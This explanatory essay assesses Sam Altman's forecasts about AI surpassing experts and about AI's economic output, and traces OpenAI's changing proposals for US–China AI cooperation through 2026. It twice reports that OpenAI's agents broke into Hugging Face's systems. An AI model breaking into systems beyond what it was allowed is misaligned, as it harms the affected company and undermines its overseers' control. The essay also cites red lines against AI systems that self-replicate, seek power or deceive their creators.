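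AI research is a good test because no field matters more to the laboratories. In its September post, OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents into six phases of research, from deciding what to study to reporting findings. Use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

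OpenAI called these measurements preliminary, and they cover only the work that researchers hand to agents, which may be less than the agents could do. Still, OpenAI was not yet leaving the choice of research questions to its agents, and choosing the right question is a large part of a good researcher's expertise.

Some expertise is also hard to write down. Cowen asked Altman whether GPT-6 could replace the specialists OpenAI consults before doing business in a foreign country. Altman replied that he did not think it would have "those intangibles", though it might surprise him. Manual expertise is probably even further off. Altman's own schedule did not have robots starting real-world tasks until 2027, and they would then have to improve a great deal to outperform a surgeon.

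By December 2026, three and a half years into the ten-year forecast, AI had surpassed experts in some domains but had not reached the forecast's threshold of nearly all domains. A forecast that this "may" happen by 2033 already looks well judged, because the domains where AI has surpassed experts include one of the most intellectually demanding. The stronger claim that it "will" happen by then is still unresolved.

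The forecast could also fail for a reason that has little to do with the technology. Altman told Axios that he suspected progress on alignment and safety would determine how fast AI advanced from then on. By then, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In December he went further and said that governments would need to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. A strict enough limit would stop developers from building the systems he forecast, so a missed deadline in 2033 would be poor evidence that they could not have built them.

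### Output

The other half of the Beijing forecast, that AI would produce more than some of the largest companies, is harder to score because there is no agreed way to measure what AI produces. Revenue is the easiest figure to find, but it measures only what customers pay. A programmer who uses $50 of AI to do a week's work has produced work worth far more than $50, and it is unclear how much of it to credit to the programmer.

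National statistics are too coarse to show the output of one large company. Walmart's sales equal roughly 2% of America's yearly output of some $30 trillion, but most of Walmart's revenue pays for goods that other firms made, so its own contribution is smaller. Over several years, AI could add as much output as Walmart does without anyone being able to detect it in the productivity figures.

Altman now expects the figures to become even less informative. According to the Phoenix transcript, he said in December that AI would push prices down so far that GDP might fall while people lived better. That is possible, but it also lets him dismiss weak GDP growth, which would otherwise be the most obvious evidence against his forecast.

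According to the headline of Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of an August interview, Altman said that he had misjudged several things and that AI is not changing the world so fast. He had expected some of this slow economic change, writing in *The Intelligence Age* that most jobs would change more slowly than people think.

### Altman's interest in bold forecasts

Altman has an incentive to forecast rapid progress because OpenAI needs investors. TechSpot noted that he made his "few thousand days" forecast while the company was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. When he announced the research targets in October 2025, he also said that OpenAI had taken on about $1.4 trillion in obligations for data centres and equipment, which it would struggle to meet unless AI improves a great deal.

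This is a good reason to check Altman's forecasts and to distrust OpenAI's assessments of its own work, but it does not show that the forecasts are false. An interested party can be right, and often knows more than outsiders about what is coming. Altman has also sometimes lowered expectations, as when he played down rumours of AGI in January 2025 and told Cowen that GPT-6 would not arrive that year.

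Altman promised too much too soon with agents, but scientific discovery came sooner than he predicted. If he had shaded every forecast to please investors, all of his errors should have been too optimistic. However, these forecasts looked only a year or two ahead, so they don't establish that his ten-year forecast is reliable.

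## What became of the call for US–China cooperation

After the Beijing talk, Altman kept saying that the United States and China should cooperate against the worst dangers of AI. But from 2024 he also wanted an American-led coalition to stay ahead of China, and in 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition as a reason for lighter American rules. By September 2026 he was urging Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to agree on a one-page AI pact.

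### Coalition and competition, 2024–2025

Eleven months after his Beijing forecast, Altman spoke at a webinar of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), he said OpenAI was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies". He wanted a US-led but "fairly broadly inclusive" coalition to influence where the world builds its data centres, with "rules of the club" for the most catastrophic harms. He did not say whether China could join. When a moderator asked about China, he said the two sides would disagree about many important things but shared the goal of reducing catastrophic risk, and should try hard to agree on the highest-level safety issues.

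The next month OpenAI told developers in China that it would cut off their access to its API. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the block would start on 9 July 2024 and cover mainland China and Hong Kong. OpenAI did not officially offer its products in either place, and the block affected developers who had been connecting through proxy servers. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* noted that the company gave no specific reason. The block is weak evidence that Altman had turned against cooperation, because OpenAI was enforcing an existing policy (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) and selling a product is different from sharing safety research.

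In a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024, Altman wrote that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI that authoritarian governments use to cement their power, with "no third option". He told Axios, "We need the democratic — small 'd' democratic — world to win here." He wanted the US-led coalition to keep its lead through better security against theft, many more data centres and clear rules on exporting chips.

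Altman's 2024 op-ed seems to abandon the call for cooperation he made in Beijing until the last of its four recommendations, on global safety norms, which he said would require the United States "to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". Fortune's summary, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024), left that sentence out. Altman also suggested linking the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that countries such as Britain and Japan were setting up to study advanced models. He proposed a fund to help countries that followed democratic AI rules buy computing power, for which China would presumably have been ineligible, although it would have been included in the dialogue.

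In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for a national AI plan. China appears in them only as a competitor, according to *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025). OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, arguing that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with them. It wanted a copyright exemption for training data, saying that Chinese developers probably had the same data and were unlikely to respect copyright. It also wanted more countries to be free to import American chips, provided they committed to democratic AI principles.

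Less than two years after Altman asked in Beijing for equal guardrails everywhere, OpenAI was citing foreign rivals to argue for looser rules in the United States.

### The 2026 proposals

Altman again raised the idea of international oversight in Delhi in February 2026, but did not mention China. According to Digital Watch, he said the world might need "something like the IAEA", and that such a body would have to respond rapidly when circumstances changed. He also warned that centralising AI in one company or country could lead to ruin, which is hard to reconcile with a coalition built to preserve one country's lead.

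Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters on 13 May that the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, Eastland reports in *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China*. He spoke hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing. One way to build the body would be to connect the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with other countries' safety institutes. Altman had suggested much the same network in 2024.

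Neither White House support for the plan nor China's role in the network was certain. White House officials had indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and Eastland found it unclear whether they would welcome guidelines that included China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's counterpart to the institutes, CnAISDA, existed mainly to represent the country in international discussions and was not set up like the British and American institutes.

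Altman made a more direct proposal in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington. He told Fortune that Trump and Xi would deserve a joint Nobel Peace Prize for a pact on AI, and that the pact could fit on one page (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*).

| | Altman in Beijing, June 2023 | Lehane, May 2026 | Altman to Fortune, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
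| Who leads | No leader named; an inclusive process | United States | United States and China jointly |
| China's role | Helps to shape the rules | Member | Equal party |
| Standards | Equal guardrails in all countries | Global safety standards, on the IAEA's model | Rules on development, testing and alignment before anyone proceeds |
| Checking | Trust built "in a verifiable way" | No details reported | Oversight by both countries or an international body |
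| Institution | IAEA as a precedent | CAISI linked to other safety institutes | Left open |
| Sharing safety research | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

Lehane's version is the most practical of the three because it starts from offices that already exist. It is also the least like the Beijing speech because it puts one of the two rivals in charge. Altman's September version is closer to his original appeal, but it addresses a fear absent from the reported speech, that whichever country reaches superintelligence first will gain a dangerous amount of power over the other. He proposed oversight to stop either country from pulling far ahead in the technology or breaking the rules.

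Between May and September, OpenAI described a narrower group of countries. In June, after AI executives had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, Lehane said the idea was a forum for "the different democratic countries" to set standards, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman's July op-ed in the Financial Times proposed a US-led forum that would make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). China could qualify under that wording. Two weeks later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called for a global approach "built on democratic values" and left China out.

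OpenAI was still asking for American leadership after Altman's Fortune interview. On 21 September it called on Washington to lead an international coalition on standards, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026). The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI also wanted shared measures for classifying incidents, and common methods for reporting and responding to alignment problems, according to Curi's *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), an excerpt from the technology site Gizmodo, questioned whether Beijing would trust the United States to define them. Two days after OpenAI's call, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the UN Security Council to have countries write safety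 standards together, according to 界面新闻's *奥特曼、阿莫迪呼吁联合国及各国加强全球AI安全合作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### The charge of inconsistency

An unfriendly reading is that Altman stopped calling for cooperation once rivalry with China became useful to OpenAI. The March 2025 submission fits this reading well, since all its arguments about China supported something the company wanted. The 2024 op-ed's claim that there is "no third option" also fits, as does the change in Lehane's plan, which included China on the eve of a Beijing summit but left it out at a meeting of democracies.

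A company can also seek a lead and shared safety rules at once. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the IAEA while building up their nuclear arsenals. Altman's Brookings remarks and the op-ed's passage on dialogue with China fit this reading. He made the point directly in his September interview, saying that each country fears the other will get superintelligence first, but that "neither of us should be taking loss-of-control risk" to win.

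The second reading explains more of the record. Altman argued for talks with China in 2024, when tough language about authoritarian governments alone would have served him well. But for most of this period he gave up the even-handedness of the Beijing speech. He replaced the "inclusive process" with a US-led coalition, and China's proposed role shrank from helping to write the rules to, at best, joining a body run by Washington. The 2025 submission is an exception because it cited China as a reason for relief from American rules and, in Meyer's account, did not ask for any rules that would bind both countries.

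By 2026 cooperation was also useful to OpenAI, so self-interest can't settle the matter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July the Chinese model Kimi K3 matched the best American systems and that its developer let anyone download it. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to want Chinese developers bound by the same safety rules.

A company's request for rules is more telling when those rules would burden it. Eastland reported that OpenAI wanted the US government to require testing of cutting-edge models in a classified setting, while the administration favoured voluntary review. Axios was told that Altman had also discussed with the White House the tools a government would need to slow AI development. Neither request depended on China acting first.

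A pact with China would not end the competition among American AI companies. Thorbecke (2026) observed in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that American AI leaders often cite China as the reason they cannot stop, although they seem to face the most pressure from one another.

### Dialogue among scientists

Scientists acted faster than governments. In October 2023, four months after the Beijing forum, two of its speakers, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, joined Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin in convening the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, near Oxford. Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI signed the statements from that meeting and the next two, in Beijing and Venice.

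The Beijing statement of March 2024 was the most specific. It proposed "red lines" against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Participants at a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and an international body to coordinate the checks. This was close to what Altman requested in 2023. The participants took both statements to senior Chinese officials.

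The signatories could not bind anyone, though. The published list for the first three meetings includes an Anthropic researcher but nobody from OpenAI. OpenAI's plan for a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 may also conflict with the red line on self-improvement, depending on how much human control the company keeps.

### Talks between governments

The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the talks made no meaningful progress because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Later that year the two countries declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Official talks then stopped for about two years.

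Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. American officials hoped to set up a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate before Xi's return visit in September, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). After many delays, the two governments put AI and trade on the agenda of a single meeting.

The Washington summit still produced more than that article's title predicted. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", where "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue, but the two governments' texts, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation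 On AI* (2026), otherwise match closely. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun.

An incident channel is valuable if an AI system does serious damage across a border and each government suspects the other of an attack. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. It is unclear, for example, whether the United States would have to report an incident like the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

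### Rival organisations and binding rules

Meanwhile, China and the United States were each gathering partners. On 17 July 2026 Xi told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", not "a solo performance by a single country", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China plans to base in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Three weeks earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had endorsed a joint statement in favour of AI-driven growth. A US-led standards body of the kind OpenAI wants would have to compete with Xi's organisation for members,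 and China has little reason to join as a junior partner.

OpenAI signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed it, but neither the United States nor China did, The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

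The call for cooperation has not produced binding rules between the United States and China. The September deal, as published, commits them to talk and to keep a communication channel open. It does not limit what either country may build or let either inspect the other's laboratories, so the verification Altman asked for in 2023 has not begun. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", with modest goals, because it does not expect the two countries to move in lockstep.
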